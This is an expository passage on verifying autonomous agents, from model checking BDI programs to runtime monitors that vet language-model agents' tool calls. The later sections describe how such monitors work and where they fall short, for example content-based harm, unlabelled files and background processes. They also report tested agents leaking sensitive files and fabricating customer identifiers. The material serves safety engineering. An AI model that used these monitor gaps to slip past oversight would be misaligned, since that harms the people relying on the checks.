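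Now build a larger plan from two such subgoals, with one action before, one between and one after them. This plan can succeed in 4 × 4 = 16 ways and fail in 31. A goal with two of these plans can therefore succeed in 2 × 16 + 2 × 31 × 16 = 1,024 ways and fail in 2 × 31² = 1,922. One more level gives trillions:

| Levels of goals | Actions in the program | Runs if a failed plan ends the goal | Runs if the agent tries other plans |
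|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 14 | 34 | 2,946 |
| 3 | 62 | 742 | 24.6 trillion |

Ten thousand tests of the 62-action program would cover about one in every 2.5 billion of its possible runs. An ordinary program with 62 statements and no loops has at most 7 billion possible runs, and usually far fewer.

Random tests also rarely reach the failures. In one of Winikoff and Cranefield's calculations, every action fails 5% of the time and every goal has three plans. Trying another plan when one fails reduces the chance that the top-level goal fails from 72% to 0.81%. This robustness is a good reason to use a BDI language, but it leaves few test runs that show what the agent does when the top-level goal fails.

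Real programs are less regular than these trees. Winikoff and Cranefield also analysed a business workflow with 57 goals from the car maker Daimler. The workflow has 294,912 successful runs without failure handling and between about 10¹² and 3 × 10²⁰ with it, depending on how many actions each plan contains.

Covering every run is a demanding standard. A tester who only wants each of the 62 actions to succeed once and fail once needs at most 124 tests. Winikoff and Cranefield defend the stricter standard by arguing that a plan's behaviour depends on what happened before it. For instance, the courier's loading plan works when the tray is empty but fails if an abandoned delivery has left a medicine on it. Their counts apply less directly to Jason, where a second attempt depends on the programmer's failure plans.

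Many of these runs pass through the same states. A robot that is back at the pharmacy with the medicine is in the same state after one failed crossing as after five, if nothing else has changed. A model checker can detect the repeated state and explore what follows from it only once.

### How AJPF checks an agent's code

Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) is a model checker for BDI programs. It works with Gwendolen, a BDI language designed for verification, and with other languages whose interpreters use the same Java toolkit. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) point out in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* that AJPF checks the program the agent will actually run. The check is done offline, so it does not slow the agent down.

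Two Gwendolen plans are enough to get the courier across the corridor:

```
+!at_ward : { B free }  <- cross;
+!at_ward : { ~B free } <- wait;
```

The agent keeps trying these plans until it believes `at_ward`, so a failed crossing needs no failure plan. The check works as follows:

1. The designer lists the percepts, which are the reports that the agent can receive from its sensors.
2. A small test environment replaces the real world. After each action, it gives the agent a random selection of these percepts.
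3. AJPF runs the program on a special Java virtual machine that treats each random choice as a branch. It follows one option to the end, then backs up and tries the others. When it reaches a state it has seen before, it goes no further along that branch.
4. AJPF turns the opposite of the property into an automaton that accepts exactly the bad runs. It runs the agent and this automaton together and reports any run that the automaton accepts.

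The courier robot has two percepts, `free` and `at_ward`, each of which may be present or absent, so four combinations can follow each action. The search includes runs where the robot crosses and arrives, where it tries to cross but is still at the pharmacy, and where it finds the corridor occupied every time it looks. In the last case the robot waits forever, so AJPF reports that the property "the robot eventually believes it is on the ward" is false.

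Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, deal with such runs by writing assumptions about the world into the property. For the courier, these would be that waiting always ends and that crossing always works:

```
G (A wait → F B free) ∧ G (A cross → F B at_ward)  →  F B at_ward
```

AJPF can prove this formula. Dennis and colleagues argue that a detailed simulation of the world would contain similar assumptions, but in its code, where users of the proof would never see them. Random percepts can cause false alarms, because AJPF also checks combinations that cannot occur, such as a robot being at the pharmacy and on the ward at once, and a property may fail only because of those.

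AJPF's property language has operators for an agent's beliefs, goals, intentions and last action, and for what is true in its environment. It uses `[]` for "always" and `<>` for "eventually", because G stands for a goal. It has no operator for "at the next step" and cannot express clock times or probabilities.

The action operator can also give misleading results, because `A cross` stays true until the agent's next action and the percepts may change in the meantime. If a porter walks in behind the robot, the robot stops believing `free`, and the courier's belief property fails even though the robot was right to enter. One remedy is to give the action an argument, as in `cross(S)`, and have each plan copy S from the robot's current belief about the corridor. The proof must then show that the robot never performs `cross(occupied)`.

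Proofs about an agent's beliefs can support claims about the world when combined with assumptions linking the two. Dennis and colleagues demonstrate this with a robot that searches a 3 × 3 grid for a buried person. AJPF proved that the robot either comes to believe that it sees the person or eventually believes it has visited every square. A separate logic prover then derived that the robot finds the person, assuming that its sensors and motors work and that the person stays still. For the courier, the assumption would be that the robot believes the corridor is free only when it is free. Engineers would have to check whether this holds for a real sensor, since AJPF cannot.

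### Two case studies: a satellite and an inspection robot

Dennis and colleagues' largest example is a satellite that takes up a position in a formation. A Gwendolen agent makes the decisions, and conventional control software fires the thrusters. Between them is a layer that turns measurements such as fuel pressure into beliefs such as "the x thruster is broken". The team read the list of possible percepts off the code of that layer. These are three of the properties they proved, on a laptop:

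| Property | Thrusters that may break | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If planning and manoeuvres succeed, the agent eventually believes it is holding its position | none | 33 | 10 s |
| The same, if repairs to the x thruster also succeed | x | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| If planning succeeds, the agent eventually believes it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | x, y, z | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |

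The team could not check the second property for all three thrusters, because each extra assumption enlarges the automaton, which became too big to build in reasonable time. Running real code is also much slower than checking an abstract model. The longest check covered only about 3.5 states per second.

The satellite code had been through simulations, in which a "gremlin" agent broke parts on purpose, and through trials on physical test vehicles. AJPF still found cases that the plans did not cover, such as a report of a newly broken thruster after the agent had already aborted its manoeuvre. The team added plans for them.

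Checking several agents together multiplies the number of states again. *Model Checking AORTA* (2015) explains that AJPF's scheduler keeps a list of active agents, and the checker branches on which of them acts next. Dennis and colleagues instead checked each satellite alone, with random messages standing in for the others. They could then combine the results by logical deduction, assuming that messages arrive. Checking the leader of a four-satellite line took 1,381 states and 18 minutes, and checking a follower took 472 states and under 4 minutes.

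Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, applied AJPF to a much smaller program. Their four-wheeled robot inspects nuclear waste stores using standard navigation software that nobody has verified. A separate Gwendolen agent watches the laser scanner and stops the robot if an obstacle comes within 5 cm. This is the agent's only plan:

```
+too_close : {True} <- stop_moving, +stopped;
```

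The team proved that whenever the agent believes it is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes it has stopped:

```
[] (B(agilex_agent,too_close) -> <> B(agilex_agent,stopped))
```

The original requirement was to stop "immediately". AJPF cannot express that, so a robot that stopped an hour later would also satisfy the formula. The plan itself also adds the belief `stopped` right after sending the command, whether or not the wheels have stopped.

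Another, possibly more serious, weakness is that the property may hold vacuously. The test environment printed in the paper supplies the percept `stopped` at random but never supplies `too_close`. If the full version does the same, the agent never believes it is too close, and the property would hold even for an agent with no plans. The paper gives no state counts or times that might settle this. A vacuous proof is easy to catch, either by running the checker on the claim that the agent *never* believes `too_close`, which should fail, or by deleting the plan and confirming that the original property then fails.

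Benjumea and colleagues used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, to model the program that passes speed commands to the wheels. They proved that it replaces every command with zero speed while a stop request is in force. In simulation, the navigation software steered the robot too close to walls so often that the team had to adjust the software's settings. In the laboratory, the robot stopped every time someone moved an obstacle into its path.

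A one-line plan hardly needs a model checker, and the team acknowledges that a hardware cut-off could do the same job. The design is still useful for larger robots because the designer can leave the complicated software unverified and verify only a small agent, a simple runtime monitor that can overrule everything else.

### Golog and the limits of decidability

Verifying a Golog program can be easy or impossible, depending on the action theory. The courier's program is easy to verify because its four yes-or-no fluents allow at most 16 states of the world, and execution can be at only a few points in the program. A checker can therefore go through every combination of state and program point.

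Verification of Golog programs is undecidable in general when there is no limit on the number of objects, for instance because new medicines keep arriving. A program can then use the medicines as memory. One fluent links each medicine to the next, another records a symbol on each label, and an action changes one label at a time. With a loop, such a program can simulate any computer, so a method that always determined whether the robot eventually finishes would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Also, even a single test inside a program may require answering a question in first-order logic, and no procedure can answer every such question.

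In a bounded action theory, each fluent holds for at most a fixed number of objects in every situation the program can reach. Giuseppe De Giacomo, Yves Lespérance and Fabio Patrizi proved that this makes verification decidable, even if infinitely many objects appear over time. The proof relies on the fact that the objects' names don't matter. If the tray holds at most three medicines and at most fifty requests are open, there are only finitely many patterns, and checking a finite model with one state per pattern gives the same results. The designer has to be careful with fluents that keep records, because one like "this medicine has been delivered at some time" grows without limit and breaks the bound.

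Another way to get decidability is to limit what actions can affect. Allowing only local-effect actions, which affect only the objects they name, isn't enough, because the label-changing action above is one of them. Jens Claßen, Gerhard Lakemeyer and colleagues proved in 2014 that verification is decidable if the program also uses a fixed list of actions on named objects and the logic is a decidable fragment with two variables. Dropping any of these three restrictions makes the problem undecidable again. In 2016, Benjamin Zarrieß and Claßen extended the result to some actions that affect objects they don't name, provided that the dependencies between fluents form no loop. One such action is a lift that carries whatever is on the robot.

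Claßen and Liu's more recent work on progression, which updates the agent's knowledge after each action, lets a verifier check what holds after any given finite sequence of actions if the knowledge is in one of their decidable fragments. Their theorems don't cover a program that runs forever, because it would require infinitely many updates.

### Computing probabilities with PRISM and Storm

AJPF could prove that the courier delivers only by assuming that every crossing works. The robot strands on one crossing in twenty, so the assumption is false. A probabilistic model checker drops the assumption and computes how likely a delivery is. The best-known tools are PRISM and Storm, and Storm can also read PRISM's language. This is the courier in that language, with 0 for the pharmacy, 1 for the ward and 2 for stranded:

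```
dtmc
module courier
  s : [0..2] init 0;
  [] s=0 -> 0.8:(s'=1) + 0.15:(s'=0) + 0.05:(s'=2);
  [] s>0 -> true;
endmodule
```

The keyword `dtmc` stands for discrete-time Markov chain, which is an MDP without choices. The query `P=? [ F s=1 ]` asks for the probability of ever reaching the ward. The checker first looks at the arrows between states, ignoring the numbers, to find where the answer is certain. On the ward it is 1, and for a stranded robot it is 0. Let x be the answer at the pharmacy. The robot either arrives now or is back where it started with the same chance x, so

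```
x = 0.8 + 0.15 x        and therefore   x = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.05) = 0.941
```

The courier meets a requirement of 0.9 but not one of 0.95. More attempts can't help, because x already allows for any number of them. To reach 0.95 with the same 0.8 chance of crossing, engineers would have to reduce the risk of stranding per attempt from 5% to about 4.2%.

For large models the checker usually approximates x by value iteration, which gives 0.8, 0.92, 0.938 and so on. These values approach the answer from below, so stopping early underestimates the risk of a collision. Both tools can also compute an upper bound, which a designer should use when the answer is close to the required limit.

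The result depends on numbers that somebody has to measure. Suppose the real risk of stranding is 0.08 and the robot stays put with probability 0.12:

| Property | Stranding 0.05 | Stranding 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives within two attempts | 0.920 | 0.896 |
| Ever arrives | 0.941 | 0.909 |
| Completes 20 trips without stranding | 0.30 | 0.15 |

With the higher risk, a robot that gives up after two attempts no longer meets the hospital's requirement of 0.9. A log of 100 crossings would contain about five strandings at the lower risk and eight at the higher, and chance alone could easily produce that difference.

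The bottom row assumes that the trips are independent and that the way back carries no risk. The robot has a 94% chance of completing one delivery, but only a 30% chance of completing 20 in a row. The hospital should therefore decide whether its requirement covers a single trip or a week of work.

If the model leaves choices open, it is an MDP, and each property has a highest and a lowest probability over all strategies. Suppose the robot can also use the repaired lift and retry whenever the lift fails. The query `Pmax=?` returns 1, for a robot that always takes the lift. If every strategy must keep trying one route or the other, `Pmin=?` returns 0.941, for a robot that always crosses the corridor. A safety case must use the worst value unless the designer can guarantee which strategy the robot will follow.

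### Probabilities in agent programs

Writing the courier in PRISM's language by hand creates a second description, which may differ from the agent's code. Blair Archibald, Muffy Calder, Michele Sevegnani and Mengwei Xu have worked on deriving the model from a BDI program instead. They use CAN, the BDI language whose goals have success and failure conditions, and extend it with actions that have several possible outcomes, each with a probability. They express the language's execution rules as bigraphs, diagrams of nested and linked objects that change by rewriting. The BigraphER tool applies the rules to generate every reachable state, and a probabilistic model checker then checks the resulting model.

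In their 2021 version, the choices between plans and between intentions were also random, with probabilities set by the designer. PRISM could then compute the chance that an intention completes, and the team compared different ways of choosing. The 2023 version leaves these choices open, which gives an MDP, and PRISM or Storm finds the best strategy for making them. The choice of plan matters for the courier because many BDI interpreters take the first applicable plan in the file. If the corridor plan comes before the lift plan, the chance of delivery is 0.941, and swapping them raises it to 1.

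Verification is undecidable for DTGolog, the variant of Golog with probabilities and rewards, as it is for Golog itself. A DTGolog program over an unlimited supply of objects describes an MDP with infinitely many states, which no model checker can enumerate. Claßen and Zarrieß showed in 2017 that, under restrictions like those for ordinary Golog, the infinite MDP can be replaced by a finite one that satisfies the same properties. A standard probabilistic model checker can then check those properties.

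A belief program bases its decisions on how likely something is. For example, the courier might enter the corridor only if the probability that the corridor is free is at least 0.99, given all the readings from its unreliable sensor. Vaishak Belle and Hector Levesque proposed belief programs as an extension of Golog that allows noisy actions and sensors. Daxin Liu and Gerhard Lakemeyer later found that verifying these programs is decidable in some cases and undecidable in others.

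*Programming and Reasoning in Partially Observable Probabilistic Environments* (Gürtler and Kaminski, 2025) develops a proof method for pBLIMP, a related language that looks like an ordinary programming language with loops. In the paper's example, a patient has a disease with probability 0.9. Each round of treatment cures the disease with probability 0.25 and is followed by a test that is correct 95% of the time. The program keeps treating the patient until the probability of illness is at most q, a chosen limit.

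The program never learns whether the patient is ill, but it can update the probability. After one round of treatment, the probability of illness is 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675. If the test is negative, it drops to

```
(0.675 × 0.05) / (0.675 × 0.05 + 0.325 × 0.95) = 0.099
```

With q = 0.1, the patient goes home. After a positive test, the probability would be 0.975 and treatment would continue. The loop has no limit, so it is impossible to list every sequence of test results. Gürtler and Kaminski work backwards from the end of the program, much as regression does, but carry an expected value through each statement rather than a formula. For the loop, a person must supply an invariant, a quantity that bounds the expected value in every round. The method then proves that the chance of discharging a patient who is still ill never exceeds q.

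A courier with a 0.99 threshold would get the same type of guarantee, that at most 1% of its entries would be into an occupied corridor, if the sensor's error rates are right. Neither proof guarantees progress, since a program that never discharges anyone satisfies the patient property, so the designer also needs a liveness property. Gürtler and Kaminski describe their work as theoretical groundwork, so a hospital could not install it as is.

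### Choosing a method

The choice depends first on the kind of property, then on the agent's language and the number of states:

| Agent | Property | Method | Practical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gwendolen, or a language with the same toolkit | Beliefs, goals and actions over time | AJPF on the agent's own code | Thousands of states; over an hour for 16,609 in 2013 |
| AgentSpeak | Beliefs, goals and actions over time | Translation for an ordinary model checker | The translation has to be correct |
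| Golog with a fixed list of objects | Always, eventually | Expansion into a finite model | Each yes-or-no fluent can double the states |
| Golog with an unlimited supply of objects | Always, eventually | Bounded theory, or restricted effects and programs | Finite models can still be very large |
| Any agent with measured probabilities | A limit on a probability or an expected reward | PRISM or Storm | Millions of states |
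| Belief program | A limit on a probability, with unlimited loops | Proof with a loop invariant | Someone has to find the invariant |

The first translation of AgentSpeak targeted SPIN, a widely used model checker, and covered only a restricted version of the language. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) describes the process as inefficient. It also notes that a later comparison of AJPF, SPIN and PRISM used only simple cases, the largest with 408 states, so there is little evidence about which of the three handles large agents best.

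The courier needs two of these methods. AJPF can prove that the courier's code never starts a crossing unless the agent believes the corridor is free, and PRISM can compute the chance of delivery. If a check runs out of time, the designer can remove percepts that are irrelevant to the property, since each yes-or-no percept doubles the number of combinations to check after every action. The satellite team did this and, with each result, published a list of the percepts it had kept. Anyone who relies on such a proof needs that list, because a thruster failure left out of the model can still happen in orbit.

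## Checking rules and risk while the agent runs

AJPF could check the courier's plans because it ran their code and tried every branch. A language-model agent has no such code. It computes its next action from billions of numbers, and nobody knows how to turn that computation into rules a model checker could explore. But the agent can affect the world only through tool calls, such as sending a file or starting the robot. Each call is a name and a few arguments, which a logic program can easily describe. Designers therefore usually leave the model unverified and check its calls one at a time.

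Putting the rules in the prompt makes compliance more likely but doesn't guarantee it, so a separate program, the runtime monitor, has to check that the agent follows them. Most of the monitors described here use Datalog or similar rules, but *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) uses a solver.

### Intercept, evaluate, then allow or refuse

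Suppose the hospital has a language-model agent that handles the courier's paperwork. It can read files, copy them and send them to suppliers. Two Datalog rules are enough for a small tool-use policy:

```
deny(N)      :- call(N,send_file,F,R), sensitive(F), external(R).
sensitive(G) :- copied(F,G), sensitive(F).
```

The top rule refuses call number N if it would send a sensitive file F to a recipient R outside the hospital. The rule below it marks every copy of a sensitive file as sensitive, including copies of copies. For each call, the monitor goes through one cycle:

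1. Intercept: the agent proposes a call, and the monitor holds it back.
2. Evaluate: the monitor adds the call and its expected effects to a provisional copy of its records and derives everything that follows.
3. Allow or refuse: if `deny` does not follow, the monitor runs the tool and keeps the new records. Otherwise it discards them and tells the agent why, so that the agent can try something else.

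Datalog is suited to checking rules while an agent runs because its evaluation always terminates, unlike Prolog's. Its rules cannot build new compound terms, so only finitely many facts can follow from a finite record.

### When the facts are uncertain

The monitor also needs information about which files are sensitive, which usually comes from a classifier's estimates. The simplest way to use these estimates is to round each one to true or false, but *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* shows that this can hide a risk. In its example, an agent is about to send an outside service some text based on two messages, and the policy forbids this if either message is about a certain client. The classifier gives probabilities of 0.45 and 0.25 that the messages are about the client. With a cut-off of 0.5, both count as false and the call goes ahead. Yet the probability that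 at least one message is about the client is 0.59 if the two are independent, and it could be as high as 0.70 if they are not. It is better to keep the probabilities and apply the cut-off once, to the probability that the call breaks the policy.

The same paper works through a longer example. An employee asks an agent to redact file a, merge the result with file b, and email the merged file to a supplier. File a is sensitive with probability 0.9 and file b with probability 0.2. The redaction tool fails with probability 0.1. In ProbLog's notation, with shortened file names:

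```
0.9::sensitive(a).
0.1::redact_fail.
0.2::sensitive(b).

sensitive(redacted) :- redact_fail, sensitive(a).
sensitive(merged)   :- sensitive(b).
sensitive(merged)   :- sensitive(redacted).
```

If the three probabilistic facts are independent, weighted model counting gives the probability of a leak:

```
P(redacted is sensitive) = 0.9 × 0.1                = 0.09
P(merged is sensitive)   = 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2  = 0.272
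```

Nothing in the story guarantees independence. The redaction tool may fail precisely on the kind of data that file a contains. To find the worst case, start with the redacted file. It is sensitive only if file a is sensitive and the redaction fails, and two events can't happen together more often than the rarer one happens alone. The limit is therefore 0.1, which applies if every failure occurs when file a is sensitive. The merged file is most likely to be sensitive if its two sources of sensitive data never coincide, because then their probabilities simply add up to 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. These four cases match all three given probabilities and reach that limit:

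| File a sensitive | Redaction fails | File b sensitive | Probability | Leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | 0.1 | yes |
| yes | no | yes | 0.2 | yes |
| yes | no | no | 0.6 | no |
| no | no | no | 0.1 | no |

A company that blocks any email with a leak probability of 0.3 or more would send this email if it assumed independence and block it if it used the worst case. The difference can be much larger when an agent runs the same redaction tool twice on one file. If each run has a 0.1 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 0.01 under independence. But a tool that misses a name once will probably miss it again, so the true chance could still be 0.1.

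The input probabilities also need careful estimation. The method's developers recommend testing the redaction tool on files with known contents and using an upper confidence limit instead of the observed failure rate. A tool with no failures in 100 tests then gets a failure probability of about 3% (at 95% confidence), not zero. This estimate relies on their assumption that the failure rate stays the same when somebody is trying to make the tool fail.

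### Bounding the risk without listing every case

The worst case is the solution to a linear program, an optimization problem in which the objective and all constraints are weighted sums. Three uncertain facts have eight possible truth assignments, and the unknowns are the probabilities of these eight:

```
maximize    the total for assignments in which merged is sensitive
subject to  assignments with a sensitive add up to 0.9
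            assignments with b sensitive add up to 0.2
            assignments with a failed redaction add up to 0.1
            all assignments add up to 1, and none is negative
```

The solution is exact, but every further uncertain fact doubles the number of unknowns. Forty facts would need over a trillion.

Wang and colleagues built Praline, a version of Datalog for cases where the designer knows some of the correlations but not all. In one of their examples, a path starts with a link that exists with probability 0.6 and continues along either of two branches. The branches' first links each exist with probability 0.6, and their last links with probabilities 0.7 and 0.8. The two first links are correlated, and nobody knows the probability q that both exist. The path's probability is then

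```
0.6 × (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.7 × 0.8 × q)  =  0.54 − 0.336 q
```

The designer does know how each of the two depends on a third link, which limits q to between 0.378 and 0.582. The probability that the path exists is therefore between 0.344 and 0.413, which Wang and colleagues round outward to 0.34 and 0.42. A better solver couldn't narrow this range, because the program doesn't contain the missing information. For large programs, Praline first works out whether facts tend to occur together or apart, then derives rough bounds and calls a solver repeatedly until the bounds are within a chosen distance of the exact ones. These solver calls can take a very long time, which is a drawback for a monitor.

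*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* replaces the exact problem with a smaller one, a semidefinite program. Its unknowns are only the probability of each fact and the probability that each pair of facts is true together. For 40 facts, including the derived ones, these fit in a symmetric table with 861 distinct entries. The Datalog rules become equations between the entries:

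```
P(redacted) = P(a and redact_fail)
P(merged)   = P(redacted) + P(b) − P(redacted and b)
```

Pairs are enough because any derivation can be rewritten, by adding auxiliary facts, so that each fact depends directly on at most two others. If the designer knows that two facts are independent or tend to occur together, they can add constraints that express this and tighten the bound.

The entries must also be consistent with one another. Suppose a and b each equal 1 if a given fact is true and 0 if it is false. The square (1 + 2a − 3b)² is never negative, so its expected value can't be negative either. That expected value depends only on the probabilities of single facts and pairs of facts. The semidefinite condition requires the expected value of every such square to be nonnegative, whatever the coefficients, and standard solvers can enforce it in polynomial time.

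This method can't understate the worst case. Every probability distribution that fits the given numbers and the rules has a table of single and pair probabilities that satisfies all the constraints of the smaller problem and has the same leak probability. The maximum over all tables that satisfy those constraints is therefore at least as high as the true worst case. If this bound is below the company's limit, so is the true risk, as long as the input probabilities are right.

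The bound can be too high, because some tables satisfy the constraints without matching any real distribution. For example, the semidefinite condition alone allows a probability of 0.18 that "file a is sensitive" and "the redaction fails" are both true, although the real maximum is 0.1. A designer can add that limit as another constraint without losing the guarantee.

### What the tests measured

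The team tested the method on 197 command sequences from Intercode-NL2Bash, a collection of short terminal tasks, and 377 agent runs from ATBench, a safety benchmark. The Intercode tasks contain no data sharing, so the team added a final step that sends out the result. It compared the method with three others: Praline, random sampling that treats facts as independent, and a fixed cut-off for each fact. "Security" is the share of violations that a method blocked, and "utility" is the share of its blocks that were violations. These are the results when the monitor should block any risk above 0.2:

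| Method | Intercode: security, utility | ATBench: security, utility | Average time, Intercode and ATBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite program | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 0.22 s, 0.30 s |
| Praline | 100%, 97.9% | 100%, 100% | 1.0 s, 7.2 s |
| Sampling | 60.0%, 100% | 88.4%, 100% | not given |
| Fixed cut-offs | 71.6%, 98.6% | 83.5%, 100% | not given |

Praline's bounds are also safe, but it sometimes reached the 15-second limit and returned loose ones, which led to unnecessary blocks. On six harder problems about leaks in cryptographic software, Praline was faster this time, averaging 0.33 seconds compared with 1.9 for the semidefinite program.

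No sensitive data leaked in these tests. The team randomly generated the classifiers' probability ranges and the redaction failure rates, and counted a run as a violation if its exact worst-case risk, computed by the linear program, exceeded the limit. The scores therefore show that the semidefinite program closely matches the exact worst case, but the tests didn't measure whether it would stop more real leaks. Because the team needed the exact answer for comparison, it had to leave out every terminal task with more than 12 input facts and rules combined.

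Sampling did poorly in this test partly because the sampler drew each probability from anywhere in its range, whereas the worst case depends on the top of the range. When the sampler used the top of each range in a later test, its security on Intercode rose from 60% to 95.8%, so independence explains less of the poor result than it first appears.

Assuming independence can also overstate the risk. When two files are each sensitive with probability 0.3, a file that merges them is sensitive with probability 0.51 if they are independent, but only 0.3 if they always contain the same data. When the team declared all input files positively correlated, only 60.6% of the sampler's blocks at the 0.2 limit were justified, compared with 98.2% of the semidefinite program's blocks.

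The main weakness of worst-case bounds is that they drift towards 1 over long runs. If an agent merges 20 files that are each sensitive with probability 0.05, the worst-case probability that the merged file is sensitive is 1, compared with 0.64 if the files were independent. The monitor would then refuse to send the merged file anywhere. The team acknowledges this drift and attributes it to the missing information about correlations, so a better solver cannot prevent it. A hospital could slow the drift by measuring which errors occur together, or by having a person check the merged file and reset its probability.

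### Working out what a command does

To apply Datalog rules about files, a system must know what each command does to those files. This is easy for a copy command, but an agent can write and run its own script, and nobody can prepare a rule for a script that does not exist yet. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) solves this by running the command before deciding whether to allow it.

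Tether runs each command on a disposable layer over the file system and holds back its network requests. It records the command's system calls (its requests to the operating system) and translates them into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as reading, copying or uploading a file. If the rules allow every action, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the network requests. Otherwise it discards both.

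The rules use four ordered labels, Public, Internal, Sensitive and Secret. Tether keeps a label for each file and one for everything the agent has read so far. Copying a file passes on its label, and reading a file raises the agent's label if the file's is higher. In the paper's example, the agent uploads a public report, copies a sensitive inventory over it, and tries to upload it again. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether allows the first and refuses the second. Rules that apply to each request separately, as in the access-control language Cedar, can't treat the two uploads differently.

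Sistla and colleagues wrote the rule engine in Lean 4, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, so the definitions in the proofs are also the ones that run. They proved four properties of the engine that hold for any set of rules:

- Adding a permissive rule never cancels a refusal by another rule.
- Nothing can override a refusal by a set of rules that the policy marks as required.
- The order of the rules makes no difference.
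- A refused action leaves the labels and the agent's privileges unchanged.

They also proved seven properties of the 24-rule policy used in their tests. One is that an agent that starts without Secret data never receives any. The proof is by induction. The agent's label starts at Sensitive or lower, and only reading a file or receiving network data can raise it. The policy refuses both when the data's label is above Sensitive, so no allowed action can raise the agent's label above Sensitive. A language model wrote the proofs, which is safe because Lean rejects any proof with a mistake.

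These results hold for sequences of any length. Dantas and colleagues, in a systematic review whose main search ended in May 2026, found that the runtime monitors they reviewed gave guarantees only for single steps or short horizons.

The proofs cover only abstract actions, so the team had to test whether Tether translates system calls into the right ones. They generated random chains of file operations, carried out each step in a randomly chosen way, and compared Tether's labels and decisions with the correct ones. This and a separate adversarial test exposed several errors, which the team fixed. The proofs also take the labels people assign at the start as given. In the inventory example, every other file starts as Public, so Tether would not stop a patient list from leaving if someone forgot to label it.

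On recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks, Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs within its scope and 74 of 1,590 harmless ones (4.7%). Sistla and colleagues compared Tether with Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews the agent's commands. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5, blocked 91.6% of the harmful runs and 9.7% of the harmless ones. With Tether's rules in its instructions, it blocked 89.2% of the harmful runs and 3.5% of the harmless ones.

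The 100% figure covers only runs within Tether's scope. That scope excludes runs with background processes or databases, which Tether can block but not yet analyse. It also excludes runs whose harm lies in the content, such as a malicious change to a file that the agent is allowed to edit. The team estimates that 28.2% of runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other require judging the content. The team also refined its rules on runs from the benchmarks, so new tasks may produce more false alarms.

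Of the 74 false alarms, 17 came from commands such as a search through all files. Such a command opens secret files, and Tether has to count them as read by the agent. False alarms would outnumber correct ones in normal use because attacks are rare. If one run in a thousand is harmful and Tether catches it, those thousand runs would also produce about 47 false alarms.

Like any monitor that evaluates a run by what has happened so far, Tether can enforce only safety properties. It can stop the paperwork agent from sending a patient list, but it can't make the agent order the medicine.

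### Predicting trouble before it starts

A rule about the present action may come too late. A household robot that leaves the kitchen with the stove on has broken no rule yet if the limit is ten minutes, but it may already be too busy elsewhere to return in time. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, estimate such risks from the agent's past behaviour:

1. An expert picks a few yes-or-no statements, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". Each combination of answers is a state, and the expert marks the unsafe ones.
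2. ProbGuard records complete runs of the agent and counts how often each state follows each other state. In the stove example, the stove came on in 31 of the 184 steps that started with the agent in the kitchen and the stove off, which gives 16.8%.
3. In the household tests, it uses a prior of one imaginary case for every transition that the expert considers possible.
4. The result is a Markov chain. For each state, PRISM computes the probability that the agent never reaches an unsafe state.
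5. While the agent runs, ProbGuard looks up this probability at each step and intervenes if it is below a chosen threshold.

The intervention can stop the agent or add a warning to its prompt. The ProbGuard team tried both on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini:

| Monitor | Runs with unsafe behaviour | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
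| Stop below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent is safer than warning it, but at the stricter threshold stopping also prevents most of the work. Warnings preserve four-fifths of the completed tasks and remove about two-thirds of the unsafe behaviour, but they don't guarantee safety because the model may not follow them.

The team also tested ProbGuard on a driving simulator, where it warned before every violation. With a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe runs, and the warnings came up to 15.84 seconds ahead. But in one scenario the warning came only 0.01 seconds ahead, too late for any response. The earliest warning came 38.66 seconds ahead, but it required a threshold of 0.7, at which ProbGuard also raised an alarm on every safe run.

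ProbGuard's proof shows that a chain learned from enough recorded runs very likely gives a probability close to the true chain's. For the two probabilities to be within 0.1 of each other with 95% confidence, the driving models needed between 185 and 1,016 runs. The household models needed between 530 and about 100,000, under a stronger version of the guarantee. The experiments used 30 runs per scenario or task, so the guarantee does not apply to the published results.

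If the expert's choice of states leaves out something that affects what happens next, such as the courier's battery level, the learned chain's risk estimates will be wrong no matter how many runs it is based on. The chain also describes only the agent that produced the recordings, so the hospital should collect new recordings whenever it changes the language model.

### What happens after a refusal

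A monitor that refuses every unsafe call can still leave the user's task unfinished. Sah (2026) measured this in *The Verifier Tax* using τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. The monitor stopped up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both correctly and safely. They recovered from a refusal in at most 21% of cases, and almost never in the harder shop tasks. Many of the tasks they completed were unsafe, mainly because the models made up customer identifiers instead of verifying them.

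Dantas and colleagues consider this the most consequential single-study result in their review, because many designers assume that blocking unsafe actions is enough to make the whole task safe. They also give it their lowest certainty rating, Very Low, meaning further studies will probably find substantially different figures. The result comes from one study of one type of task, with no confidence intervals. Sah tested two fairly small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, and models of that size may fail many of these tasks even without a monitor. The study is good evidence that blocking unsafe actions does not ensure that an agent completes its task, but its 5% figure is a poor estimate of how a current model would perform.

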